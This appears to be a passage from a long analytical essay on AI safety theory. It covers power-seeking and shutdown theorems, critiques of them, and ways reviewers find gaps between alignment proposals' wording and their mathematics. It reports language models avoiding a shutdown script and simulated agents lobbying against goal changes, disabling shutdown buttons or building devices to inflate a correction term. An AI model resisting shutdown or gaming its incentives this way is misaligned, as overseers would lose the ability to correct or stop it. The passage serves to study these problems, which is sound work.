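Each agent in the example has only one reward function. An agent that values B most goes right because B is there. If the ways to A and C were locked, the room's POWER would fall to 0.5, the same as shutdown's, and this agent would still go right. An agent that values shutdown most goes left, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements of its rewards would have sent it right. Nothing in either agent corresponds to a preference for power or open options. Three quarters is a good estimate of the chance that an agent goes right when you know nothing about its rewards, but it doesn't describe a drive inside the agent.

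The paper's less alarming examples make this easier to see. Turner and colleagues note that in a room with a vase, optimal policies will tend not to break it immediately, since breaking it removes options. The shutdown result is of the same kind, but nobody would trust a particular robot around vases on this basis without knowing its reward function. The paper also shows that robots maximising average reward tend not to spend the rest of their run idling at any particular spot in the middle of a room. Shutdown differs from such a spot because the robot can't leave it, so a robot whose optimal policy ends elsewhere has to avoid shutdown entirely.

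The theorems also have conditions that the title omits. They apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They also require a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries needed for some of their results are hard to satisfy, and they prove other results, for average reward, that apply more widely. An appendix also shows that a state with higher POWER, which is an average over reward functions, can be a detour for most of those functions. In its example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward draws.

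Turner and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements much likelier than others. But in the same discussion section, they state that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Both claims are about agents in the real world. A reader who knows only the title is also likely to think "tend to" describes a tendency in each agent, when it refers to a count across reward functions.

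### Dropping the requirement of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents. It requires a decision procedure that someone can retarget by changing a setting, such as the reward function. In the hallway, a procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever a setting makes shutdown the likelier result, swapping some of the numbers in that setting makes A, B or C likelier. If n different swaps always do this and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many arrangements of any setting favour the right-hand door as favour shutdown.

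Many procedures meet this condition:

| How the agent decides | Chance that it goes right |
|---|---|
| Picks the end state with the highest reward | 3/4 |
| Picks the end state with the lowest reward | 3/4 |
| Picks an end state at random | 3/4 |
| Picks a door at random | 1/2 |
| Always picks shutdown | 0 |

The third agent ignores rewards, but in the paper's terms it tends to seek power as much as the first. This makes the result more general and confirms that it comes from the number of end states behind each door, not from ambition. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random destination, which they compare to driving to a randomly chosen place, from acting at random, which they compare to turning the steering wheel randomly.

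Turner and Tadepalli also shift the question from the finished agent to the training process. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave, so changing the reward can't make it train an agent that does. With an algorithm that explores better, changing the reward can retarget training from the key in the first room to a sword several rooms away. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that this will eventually include retargeting towards outcomes that require power over people. On this account, a weak agent's harmlessness is little evidence that a strong one will be harmless.

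Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results don't apply or aren't a concern, including an AI aligned with human interests and a procedure that isn't retargetable. If developers had a training process that produced agents that accept shutdown whatever else it taught them, it would belong in the last row of the table. The theorem gives no estimate of how hard such a process would be to find. It also doesn't establish that a trained agent has goals that vary with the reward in the way needed for the argument. Turner and Tadepalli call that step speculation, and admit in a footnote that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely in implying that it describes a trained agent's goals.

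Turner later wrote that both papers made the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained agent tries to maximise, strongly in the first and less so in the second. He added disclaimers to the first paper and said he considered it misleading to think about alignment in terms of optimal policies. He didn't withdraw the mathematics, and he remained proud of the first paper within its scope. He thought the second might apply to realistic agents and still revealed something about the default incentives of systems that choose by outcomes. But he no longer drew conclusions about trained systems from the theorems, which is the step from the third layer of a proposal to the fourth.

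### Nine ways to be asleep

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the counting itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the left door in the hallway leads to nine such states, then nine of the twelve end states are on the left, and going to sleep is optimal for three quarters of the reward draws.

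Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and there is no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

The second answer is clearly better, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. A defender of the theorems could count only goals about the outside world, such as how many vases are intact. Nine ways of being asleep would then count as one outcome, and most goals would favour the right-hand door again. But this result depends on the modeller's judgement about which differences agents care about, which the theorem doesn't provide.

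Thorstad also separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking tend to conflate: that power might help with many goals, that agents might pursue it, and that they might pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that gains POWER is only better able to achieve its goals, which may be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, writing that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

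An earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea against that paper. He considers agents that face any finite series of choices and chance events and have goals about the final outcome, and he assumes an observer knows nothing about those goals. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that this may have little predictive value, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is more useful for an agent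 with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, an option that let the agent bring about any outcome without sacrificing anything would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney does not defend the rest of the argument for catastrophe, and thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of agents.

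### Before and after somebody says stop

Elliott Thornley's theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) avoid the confusion between reward and goal. He models an agent that developers have already trained, and assumes only that it acts as if it had beliefs and preferences. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. His First Theorem is that, under several conditions he describes as innocuous-seeming, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.

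His proof doesn't need numbers, but they make the theorem easier to follow. Suppose the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 0.1 if the agent interferes to prevent it, 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, and 0.9 if the agent tries to cause a press. Shutdown is worth 2. The agent first expects continuing to be worth 10, but lowers its estimate to −5 when somebody urgently asks it to stop.

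| Action | Expected value before the request | Expected value after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a press | 9.2 | −4.3 |
| Leave the button alone | 6 | −1.5 |
| Cause a press | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem argues that people who use the theorem to support fears of catastrophe consider only the first column. His counterexample is his dog, which prefers to eat what it has found until he tells it to drop it, and then prefers not to. An agent's preferences might reverse in the same way, either because a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful or because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. In the second case, the agent would violate the theorem's condition that it doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button.

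The theorem holds in both columns, so the objection is to how it is used. Thornley meant his theorems to guide a search and didn't present them as a forecast. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so he wanted them to examine the conditions one by one. His later rule that an agent should compare only runs of equal length fits this plan, since such an agent has no preference between stopping now and carrying on. He does argue that the difficulty is real. His Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other, and he thinks that agents that always do what people want could be hard to build. Thorstad replies that agents can fall short of that standard without ignoring urgent warnings of a catastrophe.

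Thorstad's dog example is enough to show that the First Theorem doesn't establish that dangerous agents will be hard to stop, because a single coherent case of conditional obedience is a counterexample to that inference. But he also suggests that designers may be giving up performance unnecessarily to prevent resistance to shutdown. That suggestion depends on conditional obedience being fairly easy to produce in an agent that could evade its owner. The dog is weak evidence of this, because its owner is standing beside it and can reach into its mouth.

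The story also begins after the owner has noticed what the dog is eating. A dog that had learned to take its finds behind a hedge would still obey whenever it was told to drop one. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires agents to obey shutdown requests and not to prevent them. Yet in his extended model, the person decides whether to make a request before the agent makes its first choice, so the agent cannot prevent it. Thornley's Third Theorem covers the period before a request is made. It states that patient agents will accept losses at one step to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button, and that the more patient they are, the more they will give up.

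Thorstad's appeal to evidence also depends on the conditions of the off-switch game, which he cites as an example of this kind of solution. A request changes the agent's estimate only if the agent is unsure enough and thinks the person is reliable enough. An agent with the sign error in Carey's example would stay in the first column no matter how insistent the requests were.

Tests on language models provide some evidence about trained systems. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok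 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said the instruction took priority over any other. A team at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

These results suggest that a request can change what a system does, and none of the theorems would have predicted how much the wording mattered. As Thorstad points out, nothing harmful depended on the outcome of the task. The models also had little to gain by evading shutdown, so their obedience is no better evidence about a catastrophe than their resistance was.

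### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the counting argument to trained agents. They consider every reward function under which the agent's actions were optimal in the situations it met in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

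Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states unlike any it has visited. Rearranging the rewards of these unvisited states doesn't affect how well a reward function fits the training data. Suppose there are n states the agent could keep returning to. For each reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these states produces a function that favours staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the data therefore favour avoiding shutdown. This fraction is three quarters when n is 3, as in the hallway, and 99 per cent when n is 99.

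This result comes partly from how the model counts rewards. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but collects the reward for another state every time it visits. If γ is 0.99 and the agent can move to a state immediately and stay there, the state is worth 100 times its reward. Shutdown is then the best choice under a goal only if its reward is at least 100 times that of every such state. Turner and colleagues instead let an agent keep collecting the reward for a state it can't leave, which is a fairer way to represent an agent that is content to be off.

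The step from possible goals to "trained agents" depends on the further assumption that training picks one of the compatible reward functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar state this early on, list it again at the end among six simplifying assumptions, and ask for research on how likely each is to hold. Anyone who cites the theorem as showing that trained agents will probably resist shutdown leaves out that request.

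Thorstad thinks the assumption of a random pick is implausible and gives the example of coming across an unattended albino snake. You have never seen one before, but you know not to steal it, and being told that you could also kill it or use it to scare children hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away. If every reward function that fitted your past were equally likely, each extra option would lower that chance. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems learn features such as theft and snakes and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

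This is a strong objection to the random pick. Even the CoinRun agent, a far simpler system, didn't choose at random among everything its training left open. It ran to the end of the level, which had always coincided with success in training. But the snake example isn't reassuring about shutdown, because the CoinRun agent also applied a learned feature to a new case, and the feature was the wrong one. The snake example seems safe because we already know that the person learned "don't steal" and not "don't steal when the owner might be watching". If an agent has only ever received shutdown requests that it couldn't evade, "obey them" and "obey them when there is no way out" fit its training equally well. Thorstad's argument gives good reason to expect the agent to learn some general rule, but not to expect that rule to be "obey them".

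Thorstad offers more direct evidence in his paper on instrumental convergence. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that a machine would be too literal to understand what people mean. But it has the same weakness as the theorems he criticises when used to forecast what an agent would do. The model was answering a question about an imaginary agent and was not running a real laboratory.

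## How often the gap occurs

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of alignment proposals that are described in stronger terms than their formal definitions justify, so any percentage would be a guess. Researchers have measured several related things, and their methods could be adapted for such a count.

### Why the known cases give no rate

The documented cases include Harms's formula for power, Nayebi's first definition of a working off switch, Russell's summary of the off-switch theorem, and the diagram that functional decision theory leaves undefined. These cases became known because somebody found a fault and wrote about it. A researcher who finds that a proposal's description matches its mathematics usually has nothing to publish.

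Suppose the field has produced 1,000 proposals and 50 of them have the gap. If critics discuss 10 of those 50 and 5 of the other 950, two thirds of the proposals they discuss will have the gap, although only 5 per cent of all proposals do. The same 15 discussions could also come from a field in which nearly every proposal has the gap.

Some published figures look like rates but come from samples chosen for signs of error. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 197 mathematical claims in ordinary language with the statements meant to express them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The two did not match in 110 cases, or 56 per cent. But Qiu and colleagues had searched project histories for signs of trouble, such as a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS", so mismatches are probably more common in their collection than in formal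 mathematics generally. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) used language models and Lean to check the proofs in three published statistics papers chosen from those with public corrections, and found a known error in each. That choice makes sense for testing a checker but gives no estimate of how many papers contain errors.

### Human-like wording

The largest counts concern vocabulary. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hid the word for a technology in a sentence, such as "system" or "model", and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the blank. The score is

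A = log [ P("he", "she" and similar) / P("it" and similar) ].

A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, and the sentences they judged human-like were more likely to have above-average scores.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) used the score to count abstracts with at least one sentence above 0. In 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 34 to 40 per cent. Among abstracts that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent.

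These figures describe how researchers write, not whether their mathematics supports the wording. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples, about jobs arriving at a server, is "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it". A scheduling paper can define that decision completely, as a rule that assigns one of two actions to every state of the queue. In the partially observable off-switch game, "the person knows the version" also has an exact meaning, that her choice may depend on the version. Conversely, "this objective guarantees safe shutdown" attributes nothing human to the objective, but it might not follow from any definition in the paper. The machine learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt advise against suggestive definitions because an exactly defined word can still mislead readers, but that problem is separate from a missing derivation.

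### Missing definitions and plain mistakes

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, asked whether tests of language models measure the abilities they name. Twenty-nine reviewers read 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing a benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined the ability being tested, and 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Evidence that the test measured the intended ability appeared in 53.4 per cent of the papers.

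A benchmark name such as "reasoning" comes close to the gap, because it can suggest more than the task measures. But a benchmark reports what existing systems scored, and nobody claims to derive the scores from definitions. A definition can also be exact but contested. An alignment paper could define "corrigible" in a way that half the field rejects and still prove everything it states about agents that meet the definition.

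Audits of errors measure something different. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from three major machine learning venues and flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Human reviewers confirmed 83.2 per cent of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. The checker caught 60 per cent of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers.

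Bianchi and colleagues counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, more than half of which were in mathematics. A wrong sign in an appendix counts even if the abstract is accurate. Their definition includes contradictions between claims and reported results, so it would cover some cases of the gap. But a correct theorem preceded by an undefined step might contain no such mistake. Automatic checkers may also be weakest at finding omissions like this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

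Two studies come nearer to measuring overreach in single sentences. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,668 papers that test AI systems, reports that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts made claims about a whole class of systems. Such claims may be justified, so this is not a rate of overclaiming. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a check of five papers written by AI systems, in which people mostly found sentences that claimed slightly more than the experiments had tested, one or two per paper. For example, one abstract referred to "linear classifiers" although the study had tested only one kind. Counting such sentences is the right way to measure the gap, but five machine-written papers about experiments are no guide to how often it occurs in human proposals about ideal agents.

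### Prose compared with formal statements

The closest comparison comes from formal mathematics, where reviewers also check a sentence against a definition. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined all 488 problems in a benchmark that states each problem in both ordinary language and Lean, and found discrepancies in more than half. Often the formal version was easier, for instance because it included an extra assumption or supplied the answer. Because the paper covered every problem, this is a true rate, but only for that benchmark.

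Even careful formalisations can contain errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that researchers had translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. An audit with AI models then revealed mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

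These rates do not carry over to alignment. The mathematicians were translating one precise statement into another, so a mismatch had a definite meaning. A description like "the robot defers" is imprecise, so a mismatch is easier to make and harder to prove. The person who writes an alignment proposal also usually writes both the description and the definitions, and can adjust either to fit the other.

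Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, provide the best model for counting how often the gap occurs in AI research. They checked whether papers that make causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts, state the assumptions those claims need. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to these assumptions. Five treated a good test score as support for the causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part.

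Two coders then rated 30 papers. They found this substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling their disagreements, and in 26 under a looser rule. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so neither figure can be used to estimate how common the practice is. The coders also saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their ratings show what a casual reader learns but can't establish what the rest of a paper says about its assumptions.

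The closest work within alignment is Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). In a pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations in substance, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on whether the strength of their claims matched their evidence. The average was 1 in each of the four research areas: learning from human feedback, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, interpretability and robustness. A random sample of at least 30 papers is under way. However, the scoring concerns experimental evidence, and the sample does not include work on corrigibility theory and agent foundations, where many of the documented cases arose.

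### A count that could be done

To measure how often the gap occurs, researchers would first list all the papers from some period that propose and formally define an agent or an objective. They would then draw papers from the list at random and take one sentence from each about what the agent will do or why. They should choose the sentence by a fixed rule, such as taking the first one in the abstract or, if the abstract has none, the first in the introduction. Letting coders pick the most striking sentence would bring back the selection problem.

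Two coders would work separately and give each sentence one of three codes, which the vase robot can illustrate:

- **Derived.** "Between two otherwise equal routes, the robot takes the one it considers less likely to end with a broken vase" follows from the penalty.
- **Derived under unstated conditions.** "The robot goes round a vase" follows only if the camera works and the detour is cheap enough.
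- **Absent.** "The robot notices a vase" has no counterpart if no part of the specification connects vases to what the robot observes.

She and Wang found a real example of the middle code in a statistics paper. The paper called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails for part of the range the corollary covers.

The coders should record their evidence. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two outside coders had to support every score above zero with a quotation and a page number. A trial run before the main coding exposed two ambiguities in the scoring guide. A coder who chooses "absent" has no page to cite, so they would instead mark the phrase that lacks a formal counterpart. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) represents this as a link with an expression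 at one end and nothing at the other. Letting coders answer "undetermined" would also be sensible, as Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do in *MechAlign* when the evidence doesn't settle whether a claim and its formal statement agree.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The statistic κ measures agreement between coders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two outside coders reached 0.85. Lin and Liu's coders gave the same answer for 57 per cent of papers on whether the assumptions were disclosed, but chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent, so their κ was only 0.26.

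Agreement between coders could be low. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their introduction that agents using functional decision theory "attain high utility in a host of decision problems". One coder might label this claim "derived under unstated conditions", because the introduction doesn't mention the diagram that the results need. Another might choose "absent", because nobody has a general method for drawing the diagram. "Derived" is also defensible, since the technical section states this requirement.

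The codebook therefore has to specify where a condition must appear to count as stated. Shen and colleagues describe a similar case from OpenAI's collection of formal proofs. A manuscript requires a two-dimensional object, the Lean theorem omits this requirement, and the project's notes record the omission. A reader of the manuscript is misled only if they skip the notes. The simplest solution is to publish two totals, one for conditions that appear nowhere and one that also includes conditions missing only from the abstract and introduction.

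The other sentence is the remark in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that inferring a distribution over rewards "allows the agent to avoid problems". A coder who takes "allows" to mean "makes possible" would choose "derived". A coder who takes it to mean that the agent will avoid the problems would choose "derived under unstated conditions", because avoiding them also requires a cautious planner. The coders disagree only about the meaning of "allows", not about the mathematics. One remedy is to ask several readers from outside the field what they expect the agent to do, and to code their answers.

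The rule for deciding whether a text and its formal statement match can change the result considerably. For *Fyan* (2026), researchers rechecked 300 pairs of mathematical texts and formal statements, and accepted a pair only if the formal statement restated the text with no more than obvious conversions. This changed 56 pairs from consistent to inconsistent and none from inconsistent to consistent. A count limited to abstracts and introductions would also miss claims made elsewhere, such as the figure caption in which the robot "realizes" it cannot trust a reward.

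The sample would not have to be huge. If one proposal in five had the gap, a random sample of 30 with the same share would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 37 per cent, and a sample of 100 would narrow it to about 13 to 29 per cent. Most of the effort would go into reading each formal part closely enough to try the derivation.

Using a language model for that work is risky. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, an automatic judge accepted about 97 per cent of one program's translations, while human reviewers accepted about 66 per cent. Newer models do better, and the best of the six that Qiu and colleagues tested classified 82.7 per cent of their pairs correctly. But if a model with that accuracy made errors equally often on sound and unsound papers, and 10 per cent of the papers in a field had the gap, the model would flag about 24 per cent of them, and most of those it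 flagged would be sound.

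## How reviewers find the gap

To find the gap, reviewers have to try deriving the described behaviour from the definitions, and few readers of a long technical paper do that. In 2021, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued about a corrigibility paper that one critic had not read and another had read only in part. Their exchange illustrates what a quick reading catches and what it misses.

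### A dispute over an abstract

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, took up the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had left open. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after six steps. But it can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the savings to lobby for a later press. An ordinary agent does this, and if its lobbying is effective enough, nobody ever presses the button.

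Holtman's remedy is a form of utility indifference, with a correction that compensates for the change of goal when the button is pressed. In his simulations, this stops the lobbying. He writes in the abstract that a corrigible agent "will not resist attempts by authorized parties" to change its goals. He then promises a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents, with a proof that the layer works as intended in a large set of non-hostile universes.

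Yudkowsky commented that he had not yet looked at the paper but would be very surprised if it fulfilled its claims, which he called "very large". Turner read about six pages and wrote a reply in the half hour or so he had. He thought that when Holtman called an agent corrigible, Holtman meant that it "satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior" in certain situations. Turner wrote that if the paper's main claim were true, he could supply AIXI and a goal and get back an agent that would never obstruct people, which would be a breakthrough.

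Holtman replied that he had taken five requirements from Soares and colleagues, added a sixth, and proved that his agent meets all six under well-defined conditions. He said mathematicians normally use a word in both its everyday sense and a defined one, and trust readers not to confuse the two. He suspected his critics wanted mathematics that removes all risk in all circumstances, which nobody can supply.

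Turner was right about the word "corrigibility". Holtman conceded that Turner's reading was "broadly correct" and asked why anyone would expect more from a paper with this kind of abstract. But the abstract defines corrigibility in everyday terms and never mentions the six requirements, so a reader has no reason to expect anything narrower than the everyday meaning. The mathematical custom of giving ordinary words technical meanings works when the definition comes first. Holtman had assumed that AI safety researchers would connect the word with the 2015 list, but found out later in 2019 that they used it in many different ways.

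Holtman had the better argument about the conditions in the abstract, because "non-hostile universes" limits the claim and Turner's test with AIXI ignored that limit. But the sentence Turner quoted from the second page has no such limit. Turner also suggested a softer wording, in which the layer "significantly increases the probability" that agents will not resist, and Holtman accepted this as what he had meant. However, the theorems contain no such probability. They prove that two agents take exactly the same actions if certain conditions hold, and estimating how likely those conditions are requires engineering judgement.

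Turner also asked how an agent whose button sends it only a 0 or a 1 could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that any press is meant to stop the agent. He did not trust a learned system to distinguish people from rocks in every emergency, and accepted that a stray rock might occasionally cause some inconvenience. His answer succeeds because an agent that stops for every press also stops for those of authorised people, so the claim doesn't need a symbol for a person. It would be more serious if somebody pressed the button and no signal arrived, but the paper openly assumes that the sensors work.

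Neither critic had reached the pages that bear on Holtman's main reply. Late in the paper, he goes through the requirements one by one:

| Requirement | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Proof, under three conditions |
| Have no incentive to prevent or cause a press | Simulations, and design measures that make both costly |
| Build only agents that also obey | Proof of an incentive to keep its own shutdown goal; otherwise expected incentives and simulations |
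| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof, under the same conditions |
| Keep the equipment needed for shutdown working | A penalty term, tested in simulations |

Only two of the six requirements have a full proof, so Holtman's reply on the forum claimed more than his paper proves. The proof about the normal goal does remove the agent's main reason to lobby. But in one simulation, the agent will disable the button if doing so raises that step's car production by 1 per cent, and will leave it alone if doing so lowers production by 1 per cent. The same weakness would lead an indifferent agent to take the copper from its button's wire. Holtman sensibly recommends building the button so that tampering with it takes substantial resources, but no theorem guarantees that the builders will succeed. Turner found a real fault in the wording in half an hour, but finding the unproved requirements meant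 comparing the list with the proofs.

### How the flaw in CAST surfaced

Harms's formula for power had been public for over a year when he found the flaw in it while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He wrote that none of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it. Few people had scrutinised the mathematics, he said, and as far as he knew, nobody else at his institute had seriously vetted it.

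That is poor evidence that the flaw was hard to see. In the example with two value systems and three outcomes, an AI's rule chooses an outcome for each of four combinations of values and action. That gives 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, and a short program could score them all and show that ruin scores highest, but someone had to think of checking. A reader who compared obedience only with other ways of being helpful would have found that it scored well, as Harms expected. The error appears only when the comparison includes rules that nobody would want.

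### Ways of testing a claim

Reviewers have exposed the gap in several ways, including by working out the optimum in the smallest case, as in this example. This works best after a reviewer has found the part of the formula that is supposed to do what the verb describes. For "will not resist" in Holtman's paper, that part is the correction the agent receives when someone presses the button. For "shuts down when somebody presses the button", it is a function that reads a sensor.

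Reviewers can also relax one assumption at a time, as Freedman and Gleave did with the off-switch game. Holtman did this to his own proof, which he could not complete without assuming that nothing in the world reacts to which goal the agent's program contains. He asked what an agent could gain if something did react to it.

Suppose that when the button is pressed, continuing with the old goal would be worth 100 and pursuing the new one is worth 60. The agent gets 60 from the cars it builds plus a correction of 100 − 60, for a total of 100. Now suppose the agent has already built a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects a program containing only the new goal. The agent's own program contains both goals and the correction, so the device never goes off. But the correction subtracts what an agent with only the new goal would achieve, and the device cuts that to, say, 10. The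 agent's total rises to 60 + (100 − 10) = 150.

In simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner. As in Harms's formula, the agent gains by making a subtracted term worse. Readers would not have seen this problem coming from the phrase "non-hostile universes", since the agent builds the device itself and nobody attacks it. Holtman later designed a correction that doesn't need the assumption.

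A reviewer can also look for a case in which the formula holds but the verbal description is false. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives one for a later version of his agent, which receives new goals through an input terminal. He writes that the agent "is indifferent to who or what controls" the terminal's future signals. He translates this into a formula under which the agent's next action stays the same if a different process controls the signals and nothing else changes. He proves the formula under two conditions.

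He also describes a factory in which the proved property holds but the agent still lobbies to keep its old goal. If the factory went on building petrol cars for three steps after people changed its goal, they would conclude that it was broken and destroy its petrol machinery. The real agent would switch to electric cars at once. Before the change, however, it plans as though it will keep its old goal, go on building petrol cars and lose the machinery, so it lobbies to delay the change. In Holtman's simulations, it did this when each act of lobbying delayed the change by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not at the lower or higher values he tried. A reader who took "indifferent" to mean that the agent would not interfere would be wrong about this factory.

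Simulation made these results easy to see. Holtman's program computes the best actions over a whole run, and all the runs in the 2019 paper take less than two seconds. He also used it on the older formula by Soares and colleagues. That formula needs the expected score "if nobody presses", but the simulated agent often knows that somebody will press at the next step. The formula then depends on an event with zero probability, which is like dividing by zero, so it gives no answer. Someone reading the formula in words can easily miss this, but a programmer has to decide what number to put in. A simulator covers only the worlds that somebody builds into it, though. The lobbying through the terminal, for example, appeared after Holtman had added the people's attack on the factory.

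### Published reviews

Journals usually keep referees' reports private, so it is hard to tell how often referees catch such problems. One exception is Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, identified a step that it left undefined, and published his objections to the theory. The AI Alignment Awards, a prize competition, received 118 entries on corrigibility and on agents that learn the wrong goal, and published judges' comments on the seven winners. The comments are a few sentences each and are mostly about how promising an idea is. One judge remarked that an entry did little to develop its main idea technically, but no judge checked a particular description against a formula in the published comments.

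One of the winning entries is itself a useful tool for reviewers. Maximilian Snyder considered two conditions that people might want an agent to meet. The first is that, between actions with the same chance of shutdown, it prefers the one with the higher average score. The second is that it prefers an action that scores higher both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, whatever the action does to the chance of shutdown. He proved that no agent can meet both without having circular preferences. Four actions are enough to see why:

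| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |

The second condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D, and the first implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle.

Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to help reviewers analyse other proposals by asking which condition each one gives up and why. Holtman's agent gives up the first condition. In one simulation, it can predict exactly when the press will come, yet just before then it halts production to build a petrol car line that it will never use. The investment doesn't change the chance of a press, and it reduces the factory's output. Asking which condition the agent gives up reveals this behaviour, which a reader told that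 the agent "otherwise pursues its normal goal" would hardly expect.

### Language models as reviewers

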